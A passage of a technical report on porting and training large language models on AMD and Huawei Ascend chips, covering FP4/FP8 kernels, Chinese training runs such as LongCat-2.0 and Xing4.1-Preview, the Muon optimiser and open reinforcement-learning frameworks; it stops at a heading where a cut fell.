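AMD's chips resemble Nvidia's more than Huawei's do, because each processor contains both matrix and vector units. Porting to them can still take a lot of work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes how to run a model with FP4 expert weights on the MI250, a 2021 chip with neither FP4 nor FP8 units.

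The MI250 can multiply 8-bit integers, and FP4 weights convert to these without loss because doubling FP4's values gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. The kernel reads the packed FP4 weights, looks up the matching integers, rounds the multiplication's other input to 8-bit integers in blocks of 32, multiplies, and then applies the scales. When the model processes a long input, the software expands the expert weights to BF16 one layer at a time, because it can reuse the expanded weights for thousands of tokens.

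An early version generated about 60 tokens per second, but its answers were wrong. One of AMD's library kernels returned only zeros on this chip. Huang replaced it and found that the second multiplication in each expert was still wrong, because the new kernel required groups of 16 rows in a different order. Rearranging the weights once, when the model loads, fixed this. Another error made some chips use a different chip's attention settings.

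Once its output was correct, the port generated only 14 to 15 tokens per second. Several changes raised this to about 74. The largest gain, from 25.5 to 60.2, came from a faster way to add up partial results from different chips. On four MI250s, the final system generated 89 tokens per second for one request and 1,327 for 64 requests together. Huang checked individual components and short answers, which does not prove that the port matches the original model in every case.

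Newer AMD chips had similar problems. Shan and colleagues found that V4-Pro at release generated only one or two tokens per second per user on AMD's MI355X. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast within 26 days, mainly by replacing slow general-purpose PyTorch code with proper kernels, so most of the initial gap between AMD and Nvidia came from software. The engineers first moved FlashMLA to TileLang and later rewrote it in Triton, another open kernel language.

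### FP8 training on the MI300A

The MI300A combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, and its FP8 units have twice the peak rate of its 16-bit units. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* tests how much of that doubling real programs achieve. AMD's library achieved nearly all of it in large matrix multiplications. The gain in training a model with 1.48 billion weights was only the 15 per cent mentioned earlier.

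As on Hopper chips, much of the loss came from converting numbers to FP8 in separate kernels. The FP8 training step launched 1.65 times as many kernels as the BF16 step. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 multiplication was 1.55 times as fast as 16-bit multiplication, but whole layers ran 14 per cent slower when conversion was included. When the open inference program vLLM combined the conversion with the preceding operation, FP8 became 1.13 to 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

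During training, the loss with FP8 was up to 36 per cent higher than with BF16, which reduced the benefit of the faster steps. But the researchers did not tune the FP8 recipe, and it used one scale for each tensor rather than one for each smaller block, as DeepSeek does. The result therefore shows what a developer gets from simply switching FP8 on, and may understate what the chip can do.

The MI300A also encodes FP8 differently from Nvidia's chips. The same eight bits generally represent a number half as large, and the highest value is 240 instead of 448. PyTorch's standard FP8 type returned invalid results on the MI300A, so developers porting kernels to it have to convert stored weights or adjust their scales.

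### Which AMD chips restricted labs can get

AMD ports help restricted labs less than Ascend ports do, because US rules cover AMD's chips too. Even the MI250X, a close relative of the MI250, has a TPP of 383 × 16 = 6,128, above the licence threshold of 4,800. The MI300X and MI325X qualify for case-by-case review, but the MI355X exceeds the limits for such review. Without a licence for the better chips, a Chinese lab has to rely on AMD chips it already owns, older ones, or versions that AMD has cut down for China. Huang's study is relevant to such labs because it shows an old chip running a model in a format the chip's designers did not plan for.

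### What each new chip generation requires

Kernels also need rewriting between generations of Nvidia chips. Blackwell replaced Hopper's WGMMA instructions with a new set, so a Hopper kernel has to change before it can use Blackwell's tensor cores. TileLang reduces this work because its developers can update the compiler once for everyone, but programmers still have to choose new tile sizes and divide the work among a different number of cores.

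Huawei's changes from the 910 to the 950 were larger. vLLM Ascend, the version of vLLM for Ascend chips, announced support for DeepSeek-V4 on 3 June in its *Release Notes* (2026). Support for V4 on the Ascend 950 followed on 16 June, and vLLM Ascend lists separate work on attention, the KV cache and other parts. CATLASS, Huawei's set of open templates for matrix multiplication, requires developers to specify the chip's architecture when they compile. Huawei added examples for the 950 in April.

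Number formats can also change. AMD adopted the standard FP8 encoding in the MI350 series, so code that corrects for the MI300's encoding would give wrong results there. Communication kernels depend on how many chips share fast links, and that number often changes with a new server design.

A new model can break kernels even when the chip stays the same. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM contained a kernel written for tokens represented by 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for over a week the default settings produced corrupted text without reporting an error, according to Shan and colleagues. Developers therefore have to retest a port's answers, as well as its speed, whenever the chip or model changes.

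DeepSeek's September release supports the Ascend 950 but not the 910B or 910C, which many Chinese data centres already have. Those chips lack FP8 units, so they would need 16-bit or integer versions of the FP8 kernels, with different memory use and rounding errors.

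## Models trained on Huawei and AMD chips

Nearly all the known large training runs on Huawei hardware used the Ascend 910B or 910C, which DeepSeek's September release does not support. The labs therefore had to write or adapt their own kernels.

News reports often say that a model "uses" Chinese chips without saying at which stage. Pretraining starts from random weights and processes trillions of tokens, which usually takes most of the computing power. Post-training adjusts the resulting weights with much less data, and inference only runs the finished model. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in mid-June that Chinese labs widely used domestic chips for inference but that, as far as anyone knew, none had pretrained a top model on them. Two weeks later, the food-delivery company Meituan released a model that it said it had pretrained on Chinese chips.

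### The runs compared

The training compute figures in the table are estimates from the formula 6 × N × D. For comparison, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Model | Chips | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations | Utilisation | Failures | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | about 6,000 Ascends | 39 billion | 19 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 30% | – | similar to DeepSeek-R1, according to Huawei |
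| ZAYA1-base, November 2025 | 1,024 AMD MI300X | 0.76 billion | about 12 trillion | 5.5 × 10²² | – | – | similar to Qwen3-4B, according to Zyphra |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | Ascend 910B, number undisclosed | 16 billion | undisclosed | – | – | – | strong among open image models |
| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | over 50,000, probably Ascend 910C | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | reportedly over 30%; 9–18% from throughput | daily rate cut by over 70%, level undisclosed | behind Claude Opus 4.8 |
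| SLAI T-Rex, 2026 (post-training only) | Ascend 910C | 49 billion | – | – | 34% | – | improved V4-Pro on one specialism |
| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 17 billion | undisclosed | – | undisclosed | cluster available over 96% of the time | third in two Chinese rankings |

### Early runs on Ascend

The first Chinese companies to train on Ascend needed extensive help from Huawei. The speech-technology company iFlytek began in 2023, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than 1,000 engineers worked on it at iFlytek's headquarters. The project produced Spark V3.5, a model whose weights number on the order of 100 billion.

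Huawei researchers trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights. Before starting the full run, they simulated many model shapes to find one that suited Ascend chips. By the formula above, training the model took about a third more arithmetic than training V3. The run showed that Ascend chips could handle pretraining on this scale, but a chipmaker training on its own chips has engineers and internal tools that its customers lack.

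Zhipu, a Beijing lab, trained the image generator GLM-Image on Huawei's Ascend servers with its open training framework, MindSpore. A 9-billion-parameter model generates the picture's overall layout, and a 7-billion-parameter decoder renders the final image. The larger model started from the weights of GLM-4-9B, an existing language model, although Zhipu presented the work as a complete training run on Chinese chips. GLM-Image is therefore weak evidence about pretraining a language model from scratch on those chips.

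### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's model has 1.6 trillion weights, as many as V4-Pro, and took slightly more computation to pretrain. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of closely linked AI chips.

Several clues suggest that Huawei made the chips. Shen (2026) reported in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that Meituan said it used HCCL, Huawei's communication library. 数智前线 learned that the cluster had 50,000 Ascend chips. According to xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, outsiders identified the chip as the 910C from its network speed and its 64 gigabytes of memory per die. The 910C has two dies, so its memory totals 128 gigabytes. The 950PR has the same total, but it was probably too new for a run of this size that ended before June. The 910C is therefore the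 most likely chip, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

Meituan processed over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). At 1 trillion a day, 50,000 chips would each do about 67 trillion operations per second. That implies utilisation of roughly 9 per cent of a 910C's 16-bit peak, or 18 per cent if Meituan counts each die as a chip. xyzlabs repeats a figure of over 30 per cent. The estimate here leaves out attention, which could explain part of the difference, and the higher figure may describe only the best periods.

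By the same formula, DeepSeek got 327 trillion operations per second from each H800 when it trained V3. Meituan made up for its chips' lower output by using 50,000 of them, which together did about as much work as 10,000 H800s would have done at DeepSeek's efficiency.

A run of this size also has to survive hardware faults. Meituan's software detected communication errors, restarted failed work automatically and let the run continue with more or fewer chips. The company says this cut the average daily failure rate by over 70 per cent, but has not published the rate itself. It also reports that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model, which Nvidia did when training Nemotron 3 Ultra.

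A faulty chip can keep running while producing wrong numbers. To detect this, Meituan wrote deterministic kernels, which always give exactly the same result for the same input. If two chips give different results for the same input, one of them is faulty. 数智前线 lists such kernels for attention, expert layers and embedding, and notes that developers on Nvidia hardware can usually get them ready-made. Meituan began this work in 2023, so about three years of preparation went into LongCat-2.0.

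LongCat-2.0 is competitive but did not lead at its release. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Meituan measured its score at 59.5 per cent, compared with reported scores of 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3. Meituan released the weights under the MIT licence, so anyone with enough hardware can check the scores, but they cannot tell from the weights which chips the model was trained on.

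### Xing4.1-Preview

The state-owned operator China Telecom has published much more about its method. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the company pretrained a model with 285 billion weights, later released as Xing4.1-Preview, but doesn't give the number of tokens. If China Telecom used as many tokens as Meituan, the run took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to V3's total.

The company designed the model for the 910C, which multiplies matrices quickly but is weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory. Engineers compared a 60-layer version with a 45-layer version that had wider experts. The 45-layer version has larger matrix multiplications with fewer small steps between them, and it trained about 10 per cent faster.

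China Telecom also avoided pipeline parallelism, which leaves chips idle for part of the time. It split the weights as PyTorch's FSDP does, but only within a superpod, where the links are fast. Each superpod group held a full copy of the model, so only gradients crossed the slower network between superpods. The next table shows the effect of this and three other changes on a test cluster of 1,024 chips.

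| Change | Seconds per step, before | Seconds per step, after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the pipeline with split weights | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| Let one chip do the optimiser's work for each matrix, instead of several repeating it | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| Store the results of slow operations and recompute the rest | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Run the attention indexer's backward pass early | 28.9 | 24.5 |

China Telecom measured the last two changes separately, so their combined gain may differ from the sum of the two. The first row is equivalent to a 14 per cent speed gain, slightly less than the 16.1 per cent in the report's abstract.

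Each of these steps processed about 4.2 million tokens. Even at 24.5 seconds a step, the usual formula gives only 17 trillion operations per second per chip, less than 5 per cent of the peak of a single 910C die. The formula is misleading here because the test used texts of 262,144 tokens, and attention and its indexer took 64 per cent of the computing time in a profile of one layer's forward pass. Utilisation was probably much higher on the shorter texts that usually make up most of pretraining.

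On the full cluster, background tasks sometimes delayed the CPU threads that send work to the accelerators, and one late chip held up all the chips waiting for its data. Reserving CPU cores for training raised throughput by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192.

In a livestream described in 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), the team said the cluster was available over 96 per cent of the time and that fault recovery time had been cut from three hours to minutes. It also said training efficiency had risen from 60 to 93 per cent of that of Nvidia hardware with the same computing power. The 93 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model, settings and Nvidia software used in the comparison.

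Xing4.1-Preview came joint third for agent tasks and third for coding in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation group. Its coding score of 73.3 was ten points above that of an updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent ranking is less informative, because the model's score of 96.2 was only 0.4 points below the leader's. Neither result shows how the model compares with the best American models.

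China Telecom is now training a model with over a trillion weights and has found faults that did not appear in its 285-billion-weight model. At one point the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The team traced this to small numerical differences between its training and inference code, which it had tolerated in the smaller model. It had to align the training and inference code layer by layer.

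### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute started from DeepSeek's published V4 weights. Its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), covers continued pretraining on specialist texts and fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Both stages are post-training, despite the name of the first. V4-Pro's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent.

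The engineering results are also relevant to pretraining, because both stages update all the weights with the same kind of training step. The institute raised utilisation on V4-Pro from 11.7 per cent, with an existing open recipe, to 34.2 per cent. If that is a share of the 910C's rated 16-bit peak, each chip did about 257 trillion operations per second. Each of DeepSeek's H800s did about 386 trillion when training V3, counting attention in the same way, so a well-tuned 910C delivered about two thirds as much.

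At first, the chips spent 52 per cent of their active time communicating. Exchanges between experts, the main problem on DeepSeek's H800s, accounted for only 14.5 per cent of that communication, because the superpod's links are fast. Most of the rest came from splitting individual layers across chips and from passing data along the pipeline.

DualPipe would therefore have addressed the wrong problem. The institute considered a version but rejected it, partly because each chip would have had to hold more of the model. Memory use had already reached 52 to 55 of the 64 gigabytes on each die. Instead, the engineers split the attention layers across two devices rather than four and kept the experts whole. They also moved the optimiser state to CPU memory, transferring one part while the chip updated another.

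Kernels caused much of the remaining delay. The backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 17 per cent of computing time, most of it spent moving data and calculating addresses. Each step also launched over 200,000 kernels, including 40,000 that only converted number formats. The institute combined many small kernels and built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites slow kernels, tests them on the chip and keeps the versions that run faster.

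### ZAYA1 on AMD chips

Zyphra, an American company, worked with AMD and IBM to train ZAYA1 on AMD's chips and networking hardware. According to Zyphra's report, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), the base model scored close to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and above the older Llama-3-8B. ZAYA1 shows that AMD's software can support a complete pretraining run on about 1,000 chips.

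ZAYA1 does not show that the software works at the scale of the largest open models, because training it took about a sixtieth of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3. Zyphra also had unrestricted access to AMD's MI300X, which a Chinese lab can buy only if the exporter gets a licence.

### Where the software came from

The labs combined open code, published designs and private work. The table lists the main parts of each system.

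| Run | Open code and published designs | Originally for Nvidia GPUs | Private to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek's latent attention | – | Huawei's kernels and training system at the time |
| GLM-Image | MindSpore | – | data and training code |
| LongCat-2.0 | HCCL; a design derived from DeepSeek's sparse attention | – | deterministic kernels and fault recovery |
| Xing4.1-Preview | MindSpore; DeepSeek's attention designs; Slime and SGLang for reinforcement learning | the idea of split weights from PyTorch's FSDP | data |
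| SLAI T-Rex | V4 weights; an open Ascend recipe | methods for dividing the model from Nvidia's Megatron-LM | – |
| ZAYA1 | AMD's ROCm software | Megatron-LM, which Zyphra modified | some kernels |

Model design spread most easily. DeepSeek's attention methods appear in four of the six runs, counting SLAI T-Rex, and a lab can adopt them on any chip once it has suitable kernels. Ways of dividing a model among chips also carried over, although the best division was different on Ascend. The kernels and fault recovery carried over least, and Meituan took years to develop them.

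*TeleChat to Xing4* and *SLAI T-Rex* may shorten that work for the next lab, because both explain which changes helped and by how much. A lab repeating China Telecom's run would still have to assemble its own data and find a reliable cluster of several thousand chips.

### DeepSeek's own training

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to R1, its reasoning model. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use the chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. The newspaper's sources blamed the failure on unstable hardware, slow links between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

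Pangu Ultra MoE had come out three months earlier, so the same generation of chips could evidently support a large training run. The difference probably came from each lab's experience with Huawei's software and how closely it had built its model and code around one maker's chips. DeepSeek had designed its training system for Hopper GPUs, down to individual instructions. It would have had to replace much of that system while trying to finish a new model quickly.

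DeepSeek appears to have pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips as well. 数智前线 cites media reports that it did, and Shen writes that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. DeepSeek's use of FP8 in training is further evidence, because the 910C's arithmetic units do not support that number format. It is less clear which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy, but did not say how the government knew.

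DeepSeek still wants to train on more domestic chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that this was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. These are probably the 950DT, which Epoch AI also lists for that quarter.

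The 950DT has FP8 units, so DeepSeek could keep its number formats and use its new Ascend kernels. If 16,000 of the 160,000 chips it reportedly plans to install ran at a sixth of their 8-bit peak, as the H800s did for V3, they could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about six weeks. That utilisation is an assumption, because DeepSeek has published the 950DT's speed only for inference.

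## Open training code from Chinese labs other than DeepSeek

Other Chinese companies have published code for parts of training that DeepSeek's tools do not cover, such as the optimiser and the system that runs reinforcement learning. The table lists the main projects.

| Project | Developer | What the code does | Licence | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| veScale | ByteDance | splits a model across chips | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia |
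| Pai-Megatron-Patch | Alibaba | adapts Nvidia's Megatron-LM to popular open models | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia |
| MindSpeed | Huawei | runs Megatron-LM programs on Ascend | open source | Ascend |
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | runs the Muon optimiser on many chips | MIT | Nvidia |
| verl | ByteDance | reinforcement learning | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia, AMD, Ascend |
| slime | Zhipu | reinforcement learning | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia, AMD |
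| AReaL | Ant Group | reinforcement learning | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia |
| checkpoint-engine | Moonshot AI | sends new weights to the chips that generate answers | MIT | Nvidia |
| FlagOS | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | kernels, compiler and training framework for many chips | mostly Apache 2.0 | Nvidia and several Chinese makers |

### Pretraining systems

ByteDance achieved its best published pretraining result with a system that outsiders cannot download. *MegaScale* (2024) reports 55.2 per cent utilisation in training a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs, 1.34 times the figure for Megatron-LM. A lab using Megatron-LM would need about 4,000 more GPUs to train the model as quickly. However, ByteDance also changed the model's layers and the optimiser, so a lab that replaced only its training code would gain less.

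In a conference talk on MegaScale, Jiang (2024) pointed the audience to the veScale repository for code. ByteDance released a checkpointing system and pipeline parallelism there in 2024, but has since moved the old code to a "legacy" folder and promised a new version. ByteDance's *veScale* page describes the public code as "a small piece" of an internal library.

The papers describe much more. *veScale* (2025) reports training about 2.2 times as fast as other leading systems. *Breaking the FSDP Bottleneck with veScale-FSDP for Structure-Aware Training* (jianyuh, 2026) describes a newer component that splits weights without cutting through the blocks and matrices that newer training methods need to keep whole. For now, ByteDance's more usable release is VeOmni, a PyTorch-based framework for models that handle text, images, audio and video, which ByteDance Seed (2025) published in August.

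Alibaba and Huawei both extend Megatron-LM. Alibaba's Pai-Megatron-Patch provides training scripts for models such as Qwen and DeepSeek-V3, and converts weights between Megatron's format and the one most developers use to share models. It mainly saves programmers' time. Huawei's MindSpeed substitutes Ascend versions for the parts of Megatron-LM that call Nvidia's software, so a developer can keep most of an existing program.

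*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a separate system for splitting weights across Ascend chips. In a 1,000-step test on a model with about 7 billion weights, the system's final losses were within 0.034 per cent of those from a Megatron-based system. This is good evidence that the code calculates correctly, though 1,000 steps are too few to reveal slow drift.

### How Muon works

Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, has done the most to improve the optimiser. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately, while Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of weights.

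Any matrix of proposed changes is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Usually a few patterns are much stronger than the rest and dominate training. Muon gives all the patterns nearly the same strength, so the model also learns from the weaker ones. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe Moonshot's version. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, each step works as follows:

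1. The optimiser multiplies its running total of earlier gradients by 0.95 and adds the new gradient.
2. It divides the result by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above 1. Call this matrix X.
3. It replaces X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and does this five times. (Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped.)
4. It multiplies X by 0.2 × √(the larger of A and B).
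5. It multiplies X by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. It also shrinks every weight slightly, which is called weight decay.

The formula in the third step leaves the patterns alone and changes each singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Suppose a matrix has two patterns, one 20 times as strong as the other:

| Round | Stronger pattern | Weaker pattern |
|---|---|---|
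| Start | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The values never settle at exactly 1, but they end up close together. Moonshot found that ten rounds gave a more accurate result but not a better model.

Moonshot added weight decay and the scaling in step 4. Without the scaling, large matrices would change more slowly than small ones. In a 7,168-by-2,048 matrix, the size of V3's expert matrices, a typical entry of X is about 0.012 after step 3. Step 4 raises it to 0.2, which is typical of AdamW, so a lab can reuse the learning rate it chose for AdamW. Weight decay helps in long runs. In a test that trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon learned faster at first, but some weights grew too large, and Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss.

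Muon needs complete matrices, but large training runs usually split the optimiser's data across chips. Moonshot's code collects the pieces of each matrix, runs the calculation on every chip that holds a piece, and discards what each chip does not need. This adds at most 25 per cent to the communication for the weight update. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a South Korean model, describes a more efficient method that assigns each matrix to one chip, similar to the one China Telecom used for Xing4.1.

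### How much compute Muon saves

Moonshot trained models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights using two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, and fitted a curve to the results for each. Based on these curves, Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's training operations to reach the same loss. Moonshot also trained two 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts models, one with each optimiser, on 1.2 trillion tokens each. The Muon version scored 37.2 per cent on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 29.3 per cent for the AdamW version, but the two scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

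Moonshot's own curves suggest that the saving shrinks in larger runs. The loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.052) with Muon and C^(−0.054) with AdamW, where C is the amount of computation, so it falls slightly faster with AdamW. If the curves held at V3's scale, Muon would need about 70 per cent of AdamW's operations. This estimate is rough at best, because V3 took nearly 10,000 times as much computation as Moonshot's largest test model.

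A more carefully tuned comparison found a smaller gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) reports that the fastest optimisers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion, a saving of about 9 per cent at the larger size.

Tests on larger models are more encouraging. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimisers on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and, unlike AdamW, kept improving with larger batches. This could help a lab with many slow chips, because a larger batch can be split across more chips.

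These comparisons mostly count operations or tokens, but Muon's extra calculations also take time. In the small language models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW did better for the same training time, and Muon's calculations took up over half of the time. The work in step 3 does not grow with the number of tokens in a batch, so it matters much less in a large run. Moonshot says the optimiser usually adds a delay of 1 to 3 per cent of the time taken by the forward and backward passes, and NVIDIA measured a very small loss of speed when training Kimi K2 with Muon on 256 GB300s.

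Nobody has published a comparison of the two optimisers on a model of K2's size. On the evidence so far, a saving of 10 to 30 per cent looks more likely at that scale than one of nearly half.

### Kimi K2 and the problem of growing attention scores

Training with Muon became unstable when Moonshot tried it on larger models. In a test model with 53 billion weights, attention scores, which measure how closely queries match keys, passed 1,000. Scores that high can make training diverge.

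*Kimi K2* (2025) describes the remedy, QK-Clip. After each update, the software checks the highest score in every attention head. If that score, S, is above 100, the software multiplies the head's main query and key weights by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score down to 100.

Moonshot trained K2, which has 1.04 trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single sudden jump in the loss. The run used H800s and about as much computation as V3's. However, QK-Clip doesn't suit every design. In early experiments for Motif 3, it kept shrinking key weights shared by several heads until those weights were close to zero.

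Muon has since spread widely. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes had most of their weights trained with it. PyTorch lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models that use Muon.

The rest of Moonshot's training system is harder to copy. The European Open Source AI Index notes that K2's repository includes some training code, such as the optimiser, but not the whole pipeline. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* quotes Moonshot's account of fitting a later model into H800 memory by recomputing some activations, storing others in FP8 and moving the rest to CPU memory. Another lab would have to put those methods together itself.

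### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating answers and training on them work best with different divisions of the model's weights among chips. ByteDance's verl rearranges the weights between the two stages without keeping duplicate copies in memory. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind verl, reports speeds 1.53 to 20.57 times those of earlier systems. That range is wide, so the gain depends heavily on what a lab used before.

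The verl project is still active and had reached version 0.8.0 by 2026. It moved to a separate verl-project organisation in January, and its developers presented it at an Nvidia conference in March.

Ant's AReaL lets some chips generate answers while others train. This avoids the wait for the longest answers, but some answers then come from an out-of-date version of the model. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how AReaL deals with this:

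1. It limits how far behind the newest weights an answer may be, and holds back new requests when necessary.
2. When new weights arrive, it interrupts unfinished answers and discards their KV caches.
3. It recalculates the caches with the new weights and continues the answers.
4. Its training method allows for answers that several versions of the model wrote.

*Relax* (2026) reports a gain of up to 2.77 times from AReaL. Recalculating the caches takes arithmetic, so chips such as the H20 would probably gain less. At least one outside team has used AReaL to train a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, according to *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024).

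Zhipu's slime connects two existing programs, Megatron-LM for training and SGLang for generation. Zhipu uses slime for its GLM models, and China Telecom used it on Ascend chips for Xing4.1, which is better evidence that it is useful than a speed test would be.

Moonshot's checkpoint-engine sends newly trained weights to every chip used for generation. Moonshot says the software can update K2 on thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. Without fast transfers, a lab that trains and generates on separate chips would lose much of the benefit of separating them.

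### Ant's Ling-Plus on five kinds of accelerator

Labs restricted by export controls often have a mixture of chips, and Ant Group has published the most detailed account of training on such a mixture. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion weights that uses 28.8 billion per token. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens, using about half as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 required.

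Ant did not name its chips, but their specifications strongly suggest which ones they are. The table lists the chips from easiest to hardest to obtain. The last two columns are calculated or inferred from Ant's figures.

| Device | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | FP8 | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for 100 trillion operations/s | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | no | 7.00 | 1.89 | Huawei Ascend 910B |
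| B | 120 | 96 | no | 4.50 | 3.75 | – |
| C | 312 | 80 | no | 10.00 | 3.21 | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | yes | 27.50 | 2.78 | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 | yes | 5.64 | 3.84 | Nvidia H20 |

Ant estimates that training on 1 trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million yuan, or 20 per cent less, on a lower-grade system that it does not identify. Only device A costs less than D for the same peak arithmetic, so training on any other device would be cheaper only if that device used a larger share of its peak than D does.

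At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan pays for about 231,000 hours on device D. Each chip would then do about 208 trillion operations per second, or 21 per cent of its peak. The same formula gives 327 trillion for each of DeepSeek's H800s. Part of Ant's saving may therefore reflect inefficient use of the expensive chip. If Ant trained in 16 bits on device D, a 25 per cent speed gain from FP8, the top of the range Nvidia reports, would have removed the cost difference.

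The cheaper system also needs more chips. If it used device A, 5.08 million yuan would pay for about 726,000 chip-hours, so Ant would need over three times as many chips to finish in the same time. This trade-off suits a company that can get plenty of weaker chips but few good ones.

Ant's open tool DLRover starts the same job on different platforms, using Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed or a chipmaker's version of Megatron. Ant developed EDiT to cope with chips of different speeds. It lets groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their changes. Faster groups can do more steps in the meantime, and the software leaves out any group whose changes look abnormal. The paper's introduction says EDiT cuts training time by up to 66.1 per cent, but a later section gives the same number as a gain in speed under ideal conditions. A 66.1 per cent gain in speed would cut training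 time by only about 40 per cent.

### Stability and differences between chips

Ling-Plus had loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that sometimes lasted long enough to lower test scores almost to the level of random guessing. Ant traced them to unlucky combinations of data and optimiser state, and in some cases to faulty hardware. Its software skips the affected update and puts the data in a later batch. If the spike continues, it lowers the learning rate.

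Ant also normalised the weights of the output layer, whose values became erratic during spikes. Early in training, it mixed random numbers into the routing scores, which kept a few experts from receiving most of the tokens. With these measures in place, Ant reports no further wide spikes or divergence.

Moving the job between platforms caused errors that were harder to find. Ant first checked that basic operations gave matching results on each platform, but the loss still followed a different curve after a move. Its engineers then compared the training programs module by module. In the forward pass, they found that the programs differed in how they split layers across chips and calculated the penalty for uneven expert use. They also found errors in some communication operations and, in the backward pass, in the gradients of the routing network. The errors each looked negligible in a short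 test but added up over a long run.

After these repairs, versions of Ling-Plus trained on devices A and D scored almost the same, for example 82.3 and 82.5 per cent on MMLU. Ant considers the base model better than DeepSeek-V2 and roughly level with Qwen2.5-72B except in English, but worse than DeepSeek-V3.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that Ant trained its later Ling 2.0 family, including the trillion-weight Ling-1T, entirely in FP8. Only devices D and E in Ant's earlier list supported FP8, so the company seems to have relied on better chips for its largest model, even after showing that weaker ones could train a smaller one.

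### FlagOS

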